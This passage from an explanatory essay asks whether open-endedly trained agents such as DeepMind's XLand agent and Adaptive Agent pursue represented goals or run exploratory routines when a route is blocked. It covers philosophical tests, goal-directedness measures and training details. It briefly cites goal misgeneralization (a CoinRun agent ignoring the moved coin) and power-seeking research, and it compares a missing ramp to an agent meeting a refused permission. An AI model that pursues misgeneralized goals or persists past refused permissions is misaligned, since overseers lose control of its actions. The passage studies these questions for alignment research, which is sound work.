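# How Open-Endedly Trained Agents Handle Blocked Routes: Represented Goals or Trained Exploration?

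## What are these agents, and why do blocked routes matter?

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated room in which a software agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor. No ramp leads up to it. The agent moves loose objects around until one of them serves as a way up.

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, trained two agents on very large collections of automatically generated tasks. The first, from 2021, is usually called the XLand agent, after its simulated world. The second, from 2023, is the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. On tasks that were new to them, both agents experimented, improvised tools and tried again after failing. To a human observer, this looks like determination to reach a goal, but it could also be a habit that succeeded so often in training that it appears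 whenever nothing better is available. Blocked routes are a good place to look for the difference. A route is blocked when the usual method of reaching a goal is missing, forbidden or self-defeating, but another method may exist.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment, here a simulated three-dimensional world, sends the agent an observation. The agent updates an internal state, z, and its policy, π, turns that state into an action, a = π(z). The action changes the environment, which then sends a new observation. The policy is thus a function from what the agent has observed to what it does next, and in both DeepMind agents it is a neural network.

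Reward is a number the agent receives, calculated from the state of the world by a rule the programmers write. Training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that the policy collects more reward over time. The programmers specify what earns reward but not how to get it, and training reinforces any internal arrangement that scores well.

Reward is immediate, so a second quantity, value, covers the longer run. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. An agent at the foot of a ramp may be receiving no reward, but the value of its position is high if the rewarding object is at the top. Many agents, including the XLand agent, have a network that produces a value estimate alongside its actions, and researchers can plot this estimate while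 the agent plays. A sudden rise means that the network predicts more reward than it did before, but the rise alone does not show how the agent will collect it.

An agent's memory matters as much as its weights. In the tests that matter here, the weights stay fixed after training, but memory keeps changing during play. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with access to its own history can adapt as it goes. A recurrent network can provide this access by carrying its internal state from each step to the next. An agent with such a network can stop repeating a failed move without retraining, provided that some trace of the failure stays in its memory.

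Much of the earlier work tested agents in the exact environment they had trained in. Kirk and colleagues recount that the resulting policies often did badly when a level changed even slightly. One answer is procedural generation, in which a program builds levels or tasks automatically, usually from a random number, so that agents can train on a great many of them. In Procgen, a suite of simple video games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 generated levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. A generator's task space is the full set of tasks it can produce by combining worlds, goals, rules and other players.

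A held-out task is one that researchers use only for testing, not for training. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no earlier attempt at the task and no further training on it. Some held-out tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks and are new only in their details. Others, such as the room without a ramp, are tasks that the generator's constraints ruled out during training. DeepMind's researchers also wrote probe tasks, which are held-out tasks made by hand to test one recognisable ability, such as using an object as a tool. They wrote 42 tasks by hand for the XLand agent and 58 for the Adaptive Agent.

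### The XLand agent and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team announced the XLand agent on 27 July 2021. XLand is a family of walled worlds built from tiles, including ramps, and containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that players can carry. Each player also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player from the world for three. A task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of any other players. Each goal specifies a state of the world but not how to reach it. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near, on, holding or seeing something, joined by "and", "or" and "not". DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives the example "be near the purple cube or put the yellow sphere on the red floor".

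The agent sees a first-person image, senses the forces on anything it is holding, and receives an encoding of its own goal. Because the goal is one of its inputs, its policy is called goal-conditioned. It does not see other players' goals or its own reward, so it can tell whether it has succeeded only from its observations. The simulator gives a reward of 1 at every step in which the goal is satisfied (a rewarding state) and 0 otherwise, over 900 steps, or about two minutes. Training maximises the expected value of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀, where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ makes earlier reward count for more.

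DeepMind's Adaptive Agent followed in January 2023. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) placed it in XLand 2.0, an extended version of XLand where objects can react with one another. Under one production rule, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both disappear when they come near each other and be replaced by something else. The task can hide these rules partly or completely, so the player has to discover them by trying things out. Some rules are dead ends because triggering them can destroy an object that the task requires and make the goal unreachable.

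The agent usually gets several attempts at a task. If it had only one, a dead end would mean failure. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets. A run of trials on the same task is an episode, and the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. It receives an image, its goal, any visible rules, the trial, the time, and its previous action and reward. The reward gives it direct information about its success, which the XLand agent did not receive. The agent was trained with a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network trains across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one within its memory. Bauer and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023.

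Both agents are now historical systems. DeepMind's later agent for virtual worlds, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), builds on the Gemini language model and can carry out tasks in games it was not trained on. Developers have also extended broad task training beyond games. *Agent-World* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across many synthetic environments in which language-model agents operate software tools. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a training stage that began with 10,000 tool-use tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000 of those tasks after filtering. The only reward was an automatic check of each task's outcome. As scores rose during that stage, the agent's runs grew from about 14,000 to about 16,500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Either better planning or more trial and error could explain that pattern.

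One advantage of studying persistence in the older agents is that they had not learned from human writing, in which people explain how to get round obstacles and praise those who keep going. Any persistence they show came from reward on generated tasks, which narrows the possible causes. The question applies to any agent trained on a broad distribution of tasks, including one that meets a refused permission or a missing file instead of a missing ramp.

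### Two interpretations of persistence

On one interpretation, the agent represents an outcome and looks for ways to achieve it. A represented goal here is an internal state that specifies what would count as success and helps cause the agent's choice of actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a closely related definition, on which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours.

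Ngo and colleagues use the example of PlaNet, a 2018 agent with clearly separate parts. One learned model predicts how the world will change after an action, and another predicts reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the reward along the way and refines its plan accordingly. An agent like this could cope with a blocked route. If its predictions are accurate, sequences that depend on the missing ramp will score badly, and a sequence that stacks a slab against the ledge may score well even if the agent has never performed it. A single network without these separate parts might do something similar if it came to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activity. How far existing networks do this is an important open question, according to Ngo and colleagues.

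Theory gives some support for expecting at least part of this machinery. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned to predict its environment accurately if it performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough variety of simple tasks with goals, whatever its architecture or training. But we can't assume that an agent meets this performance condition in situations its training never contained. The proof also recovers a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goal, which shows that the policy carries information about consequences, but not that the agent consults this information when a ramp is missing.

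On the other interpretation, training across many tasks has given the agent exploratory heuristics, which are routines that usually help when nothing else works. For example, the agent might pick up a nearby object, put it down elsewhere, look at the result and repeat until the scene fits the goal. It has to recognise success but does not have to work out beforehand which action will lead to it. In a small room with a handful of movable objects, such a routine will find a solution by chance fairly often, and training that rewards results will strengthen it.

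DeepMind's researchers have used terms from both interpretations. In 2021 they described the XLand agent's experimenting as general, heuristic behaviour and admitted that it was "difficult to pinpoint intentionality", because what the agents did often looked accidental yet happened consistently. In 2023 Bauer and colleagues wrote of "hypothesis-driven exploration" in the Adaptive Agent, which suggests something closer to deliberate testing. These descriptions do little to settle which interpretation is right, because a trained routine for combining objects can look very much like a series of experiments.

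The interpretations are also compatible. Someone who tries every key on a ring has a goal, but is also following a routine that requires no understanding of locks. Similarly, an agent might use a represented goal to decide which objects are worth moving, then move them by habit. We could not conclude from the goal representation alone whether such an agent wants something.

### Why ordinary success does not decide between them

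Both agents receive their goals as inputs, but that is not enough to show that they represent goals in the sense just given. An agent could use the description of the purple pyramid to search for ways to reach it. It could just as well use the description as a trigger ("if the target is above, find a ramp and climb") or as a signal to stop once the pyramid is close.

In a world with a ramp, all of these lead the agent to walk to the ramp, go up and collect its reward. Reinforcement learning works on actions and their rewards, so it does not favour one inner cause over another when the scores are equal. A high score on ordinary held-out tasks does little to distinguish the causes if those tasks also have ramps. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) make the related point in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* that whether an agent earns its reward may be an adequate test on simple tasks,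 but complex open-ended environments call for a closer study of what it does.

Which goal an agent has, if any, is similarly ambiguous. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this ambiguity with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that fits the actions the trained agent would choose in the states it visited during training. These reward functions can differ greatly. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training equally well, so good scores in the original game cannot distinguish them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

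Removing the ramp, like moving the coin, breaks a connection that held throughout training, in this case between satisfying the goal and using one particular method. An agent that has learned only "find a ramp and climb" has no next step, and may circle the ledge or push against the wall. An agent that represents the outcome can still choose actions that might lead to it, using whatever it has learned about slabs and gadgets. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which is about goals in humans and other animals, treats this capacity to combine a goal with new knowledge about the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

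Still, a blocked route is an imperfect test. An agent with a good exploratory heuristic also keeps acting when the ramp is gone, and sometimes gets up the ledge by luck. Failure is ambiguous too, since according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour. For example, an agent could represent the pyramid but be too clumsy to place a slab. The actions an agent picks once the route has gone, and what inside the network leads it to pick them, are therefore more informative than whether it arrives.

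## What would distinguish pursuing a goal from running a useful routine?

Biologists faced this problem with animals long before neural networks. A salmon corrects its course as it returns to the stream where it hatched. We naturally call the stream its goal, though we can observe only its swimming. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to explain what makes such behaviour goal-directed without appealing to anything hidden inside the animal.

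### Persistence with varied means

One proposed mark of goal-directedness is plasticity, the capacity to reach the same end in different ways. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite set out the concept in 1947, and Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still bases its definition of goal-directedness on it. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with persistence. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel called behaviour persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to events that would otherwise keep the system from its goal. The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90%. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how much water they remove and the muscles change how much they release.

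Both DeepMind agents easily meet this standard, since they keep going when a ramp is missing and try other objects. But so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way we push it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau answered with a pendulum whose steel bob hangs above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism act independently to bring the bob back to rest, but nobody would say the magnet gives the pendulum a goal.

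Thermostats are harder to dismiss, because they sense a temperature and act to correct it. The philosopher Tugby thinks they are arguably goal-directed. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, shows that this description adds little. Instead of saying that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees, we can say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and that one mechanism explains everything the thermostat does.

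The same substitution might work for a trained agent. We could replace "it is trying to reach the pyramid" with "it moves loose objects towards the ledge until the pyramid is close". If that rule fits everything the agent does, the goal adds nothing to the explanation. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a similar case in nature. Portia spiders make detours around obstacles while hunting, even when this means losing sight of their prey, and they seem to scan the terrain before setting out. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines in their field of vision, which gets them round obstacles very well without planning.

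Okasha concludes that behaviour falls far short of determining a process's goal. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, so we cannot infer its goal from where it ends up. People are the least controversial example of having goals, yet they often give up or change their minds. Okasha prefers to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Whether such a state exists is a question about mechanism, but psychologists have found ways to gather evidence for it from behaviour, provided they intervene at the right point.

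### Two tests from the psychology of action

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it currently wants food and expects pressing to bring it. Psychologists call this goal-directed behavior. The press may instead be habitual, triggered by the sight of the lever because pressing has often been rewarded. The pressing looks the same in both cases, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the two kinds of control can also combine to produce a single action.

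The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for distinguishing goal pursuit from routine. To count as pursuing a goal, behaviour must depend on both the current value of the outcome and knowledge of what the action brings about.

Experimenters test for outcome value by making the food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food. A goal-directed rat presses less from the start because it combines what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food, while a habitual rat keeps pressing. Withholding the food is essential because even a habit would fade if each press brought something unpleasant.

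To test whether an animal knows the consequences of its action, experimenters change what the action does. In contingency degradation, the version Balleine describes in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, they raise the probability that the outcome occurs without the action. Once food arrives just as often whether or not a rat presses, a rat that tracks the effect of pressing has no reason to continue.

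Okasha finds the demand for causal knowledge too strict as a general definition, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which reward. But the strictness is useful for blocked routes, because the dispute there is about whether an agent picks a slab because of what the slab will do. A more practical weakness is that a rat can fail these tests because it is confused or forgetful, so passing is more informative than failing.

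Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to run the same tests on a neural network, as part of a proposal for studying compulsive behaviour. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, only the copy with long training should carry on as before. But extended training may not produce habits. Schulz and Scheuber cite five attempts to create them this way in healthy people, all of which failed.

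The procedure needs adapting for DeepMind's agents. Setting the reward to zero would have no effect on the trained XLand agent, which does not observe its reward and whose weights no longer change. Researchers can instead change the goal it receives. But the description of a new goal is also a new cue. An agent that has trained on a vast number of goals may have learned a suitable response to each kind of goal, so it could switch targets promptly without weighing outcomes. The Adaptive Agent receives its reward as an input, so in principle it could discover during an episode that an outcome is no longer rewarded.

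Schulz and Scheuber put little trust in behaviour alone, because a simple task can be solved in many ways. Their design is informative because it silences the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If the agent then starts to act on the outcome's current value, a habit had been overriding knowledge it already had. The experiment is possible only where researchers can tell this pathway apart from the one that uses knowledge of the outcome.

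*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports mixed results from a recent experiment in which the model GPT-OSS-20B moves through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. So the agent usually left the key alone when it was no longer needed, but the key still influenced some of its moves.

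### Formal measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper proposes a measure of how much attributing the goal helps, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Imagine a mouse that can see whether some cheese lies to its left or its right. It gets a utility U of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. A model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives each move d in situation s a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), where β sets how reliably the mouse takes the better option. For a single decision among n options,

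MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n),

where π_β is the model and the average runs over what the real mouse, with policy π, does. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model has an average log-probability of −0.50. Blind guessing between two moves has −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

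An agent that performs perfectly on an easy goal still gets a low goal-directedness score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small grid from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies would have done well by accident. If an agent can climb a ledge with almost any object, its success is therefore poor evidence that it is pursuing a goal. For a goal-conditioned agent, the calculation must also include the instruction, or it will miss much of the agent's goal-directedness. The score describes only the situations in which researchers measured it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the agent's behavior, and removing a ramp is one such intervention.

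*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if an intervention changed the effects of its actions. This expresses Dickinson's requirement about consequences in terms of causal models. In one example, a mouse on ice moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three times in four, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this and wanted the cheese should choose left.

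A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to how actions affect the world, but the finished policy generally does not, because it is frozen. Memory complicates this conclusion, since both of DeepMind's agents can change what they do after a failure while their weights stay fixed. But a simple list of failed attempts would be enough for an agent to adapt this way, without foreseeing the failure.

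Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse determined to find cheese from an idle one. It is also unclear how specifically to define the goal, which might be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. With two mice, one that moves away from the cheese could be bluffing or could have a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become intractable. They see similar difficulties in looking for goals inside a network, since researchers must still decide what counts as one goal rather than another.

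These objections affect how we should test agents on blocked routes. A good test has to leave another method open, because we learn very little from a room with no way up. The XLand agent's worlds also contain other players, whose moves can make the agent's own moves hard to interpret. But comparing a few specified designs is a more modest task than measuring goal-directedness in general, because we need only ask which design best predicts what the agent does next.

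### Six objects and a ledge

Suppose the target is a pyramid on a ledge, and exactly one of six loose objects in the room can serve as a ramp. In each attempt, the agent carries an object to the ledge, puts it down and tries to climb.

A forgetful agent picks an object at random each time, so its chance of success is always 1 in 6. It needs 6 attempts on average, and about a third of the time it will still be on the floor after 6. A remembering agent also picks at random but never repeats a failure. The right object is equally likely to come up on any attempt from the first to the sixth, so it needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 6 = 3.5 attempts on average. A predicting agent works out which object will bridge the gap and needs 1 attempt. All three agents persist, vary their means and eventually get up the ledge.

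The number of attempts is useful but not decisive evidence. An agent that can rule out three of the six objects because they would roll away, and remembers which of the others have failed, needs two attempts on average. Researchers need to test many rooms because an agent choosing at random would be right on its first attempt in one room out of six, but would do this in three rooms in a row only once in 216 times.

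A more serious problem is that a routine can also succeed at the first attempt. If slabs usually made good ramps in training, the agent may have learned to take a slab to any ledge. If we scored agents on their first choice, this one would have the maximum MEG of log 6, or about 1.79, the same as the predicting agent, while the forgetful and remembering agents would score 0. To tell the slab habit from prediction, we could make the slab visibly too short and leave a box of the right height beside it. An agent that predicts consequences would take the box on its first attempt, while one with the habit would take the slab.

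If the goal changes to being next to a yellow cube, one of the six objects on the floor, the agent's behavior depends on whether it has a goal-dependent stopping condition, a check that ends its activity when the current goal is satisfied. Biologists have long treated stopping as significant. Okasha reports that for the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, a goal-directed process has an endpoint that stops it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama likewise require that the way an action ends depend on its goal, whether it ends in success or in giving up.

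With such a check, the forgetful agent keeps taking objects to the ledge as before and stops when it happens to pick up the cube, on average at the sixth pick. The remembering agent needs 3.5 picks on average if it starts with an empty memory. If it had already rejected the cube as a ramp, it might never touch it again, and would then do worse than the forgetful agent. Without the check, both agents may pick up the cube, carry it to the ledge and move on to another object.

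What the predicting agent does depends on what it can predict. If it can predict only which object will bridge the gap, it builds a working ramp but climbs to the wrong place. With a stopping condition, it could detect that it had not succeeded, but it still wouldn't know where to go. If it can predict the results of its actions more generally and compares them with the current goal, it walks straight to the cube. It may not need a separate check for success, as long as staying put is one of the actions it compares.

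In the final case, the agent starts beside the cube, so the goal is already satisfied. An agent of any of these designs will stay there if it has the stopping condition. Without one, the forgetful and remembering agents start moving objects and may leave the rewarding state. The agent that can only predict ramps builds an unnecessary ramp. The more general predictor stays put unless its design forces it to keep choosing objects to move. Staying put is therefore good evidence that an agent recognises success, but not evidence of how it would have searched for a way to succeed.

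### Recognising success and choosing means

Whether an agent represents what counts as success is a separate question from whether it uses predictions of consequences to choose its means. The forgetful agent with a stopping condition has a minimal represented goal, because its check specifies success and helps determine whether it acts again. But it doesn't use predictions to choose its means, and its goal has no influence on which object it picks up next.

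These abilities may be hard to locate separately inside a network. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that a description of the world and a ranking of what is desirable in it, usually treated as separate, emerge together. On their account, a hungry rat groups routes through a maze by whether they are likely to lead to food. A trained agent might similarly represent a slab as something to climb on, with no separate, neutral description of it. Experiments could still show whether the agent's choices respond to changed goals and consequences, even if no single component handled either.

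Theory only partly settles whether these agents must be able to predict the effects of their actions. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent need not have learned how the world changes to be optimal at goals it must reach with its next action. Longer sequences do require that knowledge, and reaching the pyramid takes at least fetching, placing and climbing. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which neither DeepMind agent does, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

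Philosophers also disagree about what to call an agent that succeeds without planning. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, grants reinforcement learners a minimal form of agency, but associates acting for reasons with learners that search forward through a model of their environment. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare agents without explicit planning to fast, intuitive human thought and attribute a kind of intentionality to them. These labels don't determine whether the agent has a desire, which depends on one's theory of desire.

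Experiments need to compare how the designs respond to the same events. The table assumes that the agent can carry and place objects competently, and that any new goal is within reach.

| Observation | Routine with no goal check | Routine that stops at success | Goal that selects means by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual route disappears | Keeps trying | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| First choice among six unfamiliar objects, over many rooms | Right about 1 time in 6 | Right about 1 time in 6 | Right much more often |
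| The object that usually works is visibly too short | Tries it anyway | Tries it anyway | Chooses another without trying it |
| The goal changes to an object on the floor | Carries on at the ledge | Carries on at the ledge, but stops if it comes across the object | Goes to the object |
| The agent starts in a rewarding state | Starts moving objects | Stays put | Stays put |
| Researchers disrupt the network's predictions of consequences | Chooses as before | Chooses as before | Chooses worse |

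## What in the training rewards trying again?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so persistence in a trained agent may only reflect tasks in which persistence earned reward. Both of DeepMind's training processes have several features that would reward trying again, regardless of what happens inside the network. The researchers added some of these features to encourage exploration, and others follow from how XLand gives reward. Together they show how much persistence we should expect from an agent that only runs useful routines.

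### Worlds, goals and co-players

From the point of view of one player, Stooke and colleagues write an XLand task as

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)),

where w is the world, gᵢ is the goal of player i, and π₂ to πₙ are the policies of the other players. The agent is player 1. It cannot control its co-players, so their actions are effectively part of how its world behaves.

The world w fixes the starting state, including the layout, the objects and each player's gadget. A program builds the layout from tiles, following rules about which tiles can be neighbours. It then makes the largest connected area of exposed floor the playable area and places the objects there. A 9 by 9 grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts, but the XLand agent never trained in one where its target was out of reach on a raised floor, or where it could fall into a place it couldn't leave.

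Goals are built from statements such as near(me, purple pyramid), which equal 1 when true and 0 when false. XLand has 212 of these statements, using four relations. "Near" means within one metre, "hold" means that a player is carrying the object, and "on" means touching the top of a particular floor. A player "sees" whatever appears in its field of view, and two objects "see" each other if nothing blocks the straight line between them.

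A set of statements that must all be true together is called an option, and a goal consists of one or more options, any of which is enough. In logical terms, the goal is a disjunction of conjunctions. If φᵢⱼ(s) is the value of statement j of option i in state s, the reward is

r(s) = maxᵢ [minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)].

An option's value is the minimum over its statements, so it is 1 only if every statement is true. The reward is the maximum over the options, so it is 1 if at least one option is complete. In one of Stooke and colleagues' examples, the agent can either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. If the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere with an empty-handed opponent in view, the first option has the value min(0, 1) = 0 and the second has min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. If the opponent then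 grabs the yellow sphere, the reward drops to 0. The agent can try to get the yellow sphere away from the opponent, or it can fetch the purple one and return to the yellow one.

A goal that lists several ways to earn reward gives an agent practice in switching to another when one fails, which is easier than inventing a new method. Opponents give it practice in restoring a result that has been undone. In a competitive game, one player may earn reward by moving a cube to the blue floor and the other by moving it back to the red floor. An agent that moves the cube once and then ignores it will soon stop earning reward, but it can recover the reward by moving the cube back each time.

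Slabs, unlike the other objects, do not appear in any XLand goal. Holding a slab or standing near one therefore never earned reward directly, although a slab could still help, for example by blocking the line of sight between two other objects. If the agent uses a slab skilfully in a test, a habit of fetching slabs named in goals can't explain it, but a general habit of moving objects around could.

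### Failed attempts cost nothing

XLand's reward is never negative, so moving, dropping an object and failing carry no penalty. An episode lasts 900 steps whatever happens. While its goal is unsatisfied, an agent earns 0 whether it waits or tries and fails, so trying is at least as good as waiting unless the goal is likely to come true by itself. A person who gives up can save effort or do something else, but the XLand agent gains nothing by stopping.

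Later success earns less discounted reward, because the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. If each attempt takes ten seconds, or 75 steps, and the agent stays in the rewarding state after a success until the episode ends, then success on the first attempt is worth about 47 units of discounted reward, measured from the start of the episode. Success on the second attempt is worth 22, and on the third 10. Each failed attempt more than halves the value, so training favours an agent that picks the right object first, if the network can learn to do so.

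However, value counts only reward from the present step onwards. An agent that has been failing for a minute can still gain about 46 from an attempt that succeeds in ten seconds, almost as much as at the start. Past failures are a reason to stop only if they make another attempt less likely to work, and the agent can account for this only if it remembers them.

Once the goal is satisfied, moving an object might end the reward, so the agent usually gets more reward by leaving things alone. Ordinary XLand reward thus favours an agent that keeps acting while its goal is unsatisfied and stops when it succeeds, which is the goal-dependent stopping condition from the ledge example.

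### Hard tasks, but not hopeless ones

Most tasks drawn at random would be too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. DeepMind's program tests each proposed task by running ten episodes with the current agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task for training only if the results pass three filters. In the table, R is the agent's total reward in an episode, C is the control's, and a to e are adjustable thresholds. The examples use illustrative settings from Stooke and colleagues.

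| Purpose of the filter | Condition for accepting a task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tasks that are too easy | Probability that R > a is below b | The agent never scores above 450 out of 900 in ten episodes |
| Remove tasks that are too hard | Probability that R > C + c is above d | The agent beats the control by at least 2 in all ten episodes |
| Remove tasks that random actions solve | Average of C is below e | The control averages less than 5 |

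The filter against hard tasks also removes impossible ones, because an agent can't reliably outscore random actions when no reward is available. As a result, the agent rarely trains on tasks where giving up would work just as well as trying. If it keeps trying in a room with no solution, that may only be because it never had a reason to learn to recognize such rooms.

The filter against random solutions counts against the crudest version of the exploratory-heuristic explanation, because it removes tasks where aimless movement earns much reward. But the control picks a new random action at every step, so it will rarely pick up an object and carry it across a room. An agent that repeatedly moves objects and checks the result is far more effective, and the filter doesn't remove tasks just because such an agent can solve them.

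This filter probably also removes many tasks that start with the goal already satisfied, because even a random control policy collects some reward before it disturbs anything. The XLand agent would then have had plenty of practice at staying put after reaching a goal itself, but less at leaving a room alone from the start.

The thresholds changed during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. From time to time the program replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and made small random changes to the copy's settings. In the first two generations of agents, "stronger" meant higher participation, the percentage of tasks in which an agent earns any reward. This favours an agent that scores a little on almost every task over one that excels at half the tasks and gets nothing from the rest.

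The accepted tasks changed as the agents improved. In later generations, the opponents were stronger, the games were more competitive, and goals had fewer options. The number of relations that the agent had to change before its first reward also rose gradually. This trend came from applying the filters to better agents, and nobody programmed it directly. As a result, the agents increasingly practised on tasks where the first thing they tried was unlikely to be enough.

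### Self reward-play

Early in training, ordinary reward can discourage exploration. If the goal happens to be satisfied, moving an object may turn a reward of 1 into 0, and the agent cannot see its reward to check. Stooke and colleagues found that this made agents less inclined to interact with the world. In the first two generations they used a different rule, self reward-play, which pays the agent

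r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

the absolute change in its ordinary reward. The agent earns 1 when it satisfies its goal. The goal then flips, so that it next earns 1 for making the original goal false again, and so on without a reset. Stooke and colleagues compare this to a game between two players with opposite goals who take turns, except that the same agent plays both.

Suppose an agent reaches a purple pyramid at the fourth of nine steps and stays there. Its ordinary rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which total 6, but self reward-play gives it 1. If it instead leaves at the seventh step and returns at the ninth, its ordinary rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which total 4, but self reward-play gives it 3. The program also sets the discount factor to zero whenever the reward changes, so nothing that happens later counts towards the actions that led to the change. The agent therefore learns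 to reach the next change as quickly as possible.

The rule also keeps producing tasks of a suitable difficulty. An agent that has just put a cube on the red floor can usually take it off again, and doing so gives it more practice with the same objects.

Self reward-play comes closer than anything else in the two training processes to rewarding an agent for disturbing its surroundings, but throwing a sphere across the room earns nothing unless it makes the goal true or false. An agent could still develop a tendency to throw things about, because moving many objects will eventually move one that affects the goal. But an agent that worked out which objects the goal depends on and moved only those would earn reward faster.

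After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks. However, its 10th-percentile score was only 23%: on about a tenth of the tasks, it got less than 23% of the best score DeepMind could estimate. It had learned to reach rewarding states but not to stay in them. The next three generations trained on ordinary reward, and the final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks, with a 10th-percentile score of 82%.

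### Copying the teacher when there is no reward

The third generation did not have to learn from scratch, because it could copy the best agent of the second. This technique, called distillation, trains a student network to give each action the same probability as a teacher network would in the same situation. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. DeepMind's version, exploration distillation, uses the loss

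ℓₜ = (1 − rₜ₋₁) × KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student).

Training pushes the student towards the teacher's choices only when the previous step brought no reward, because the first factor is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

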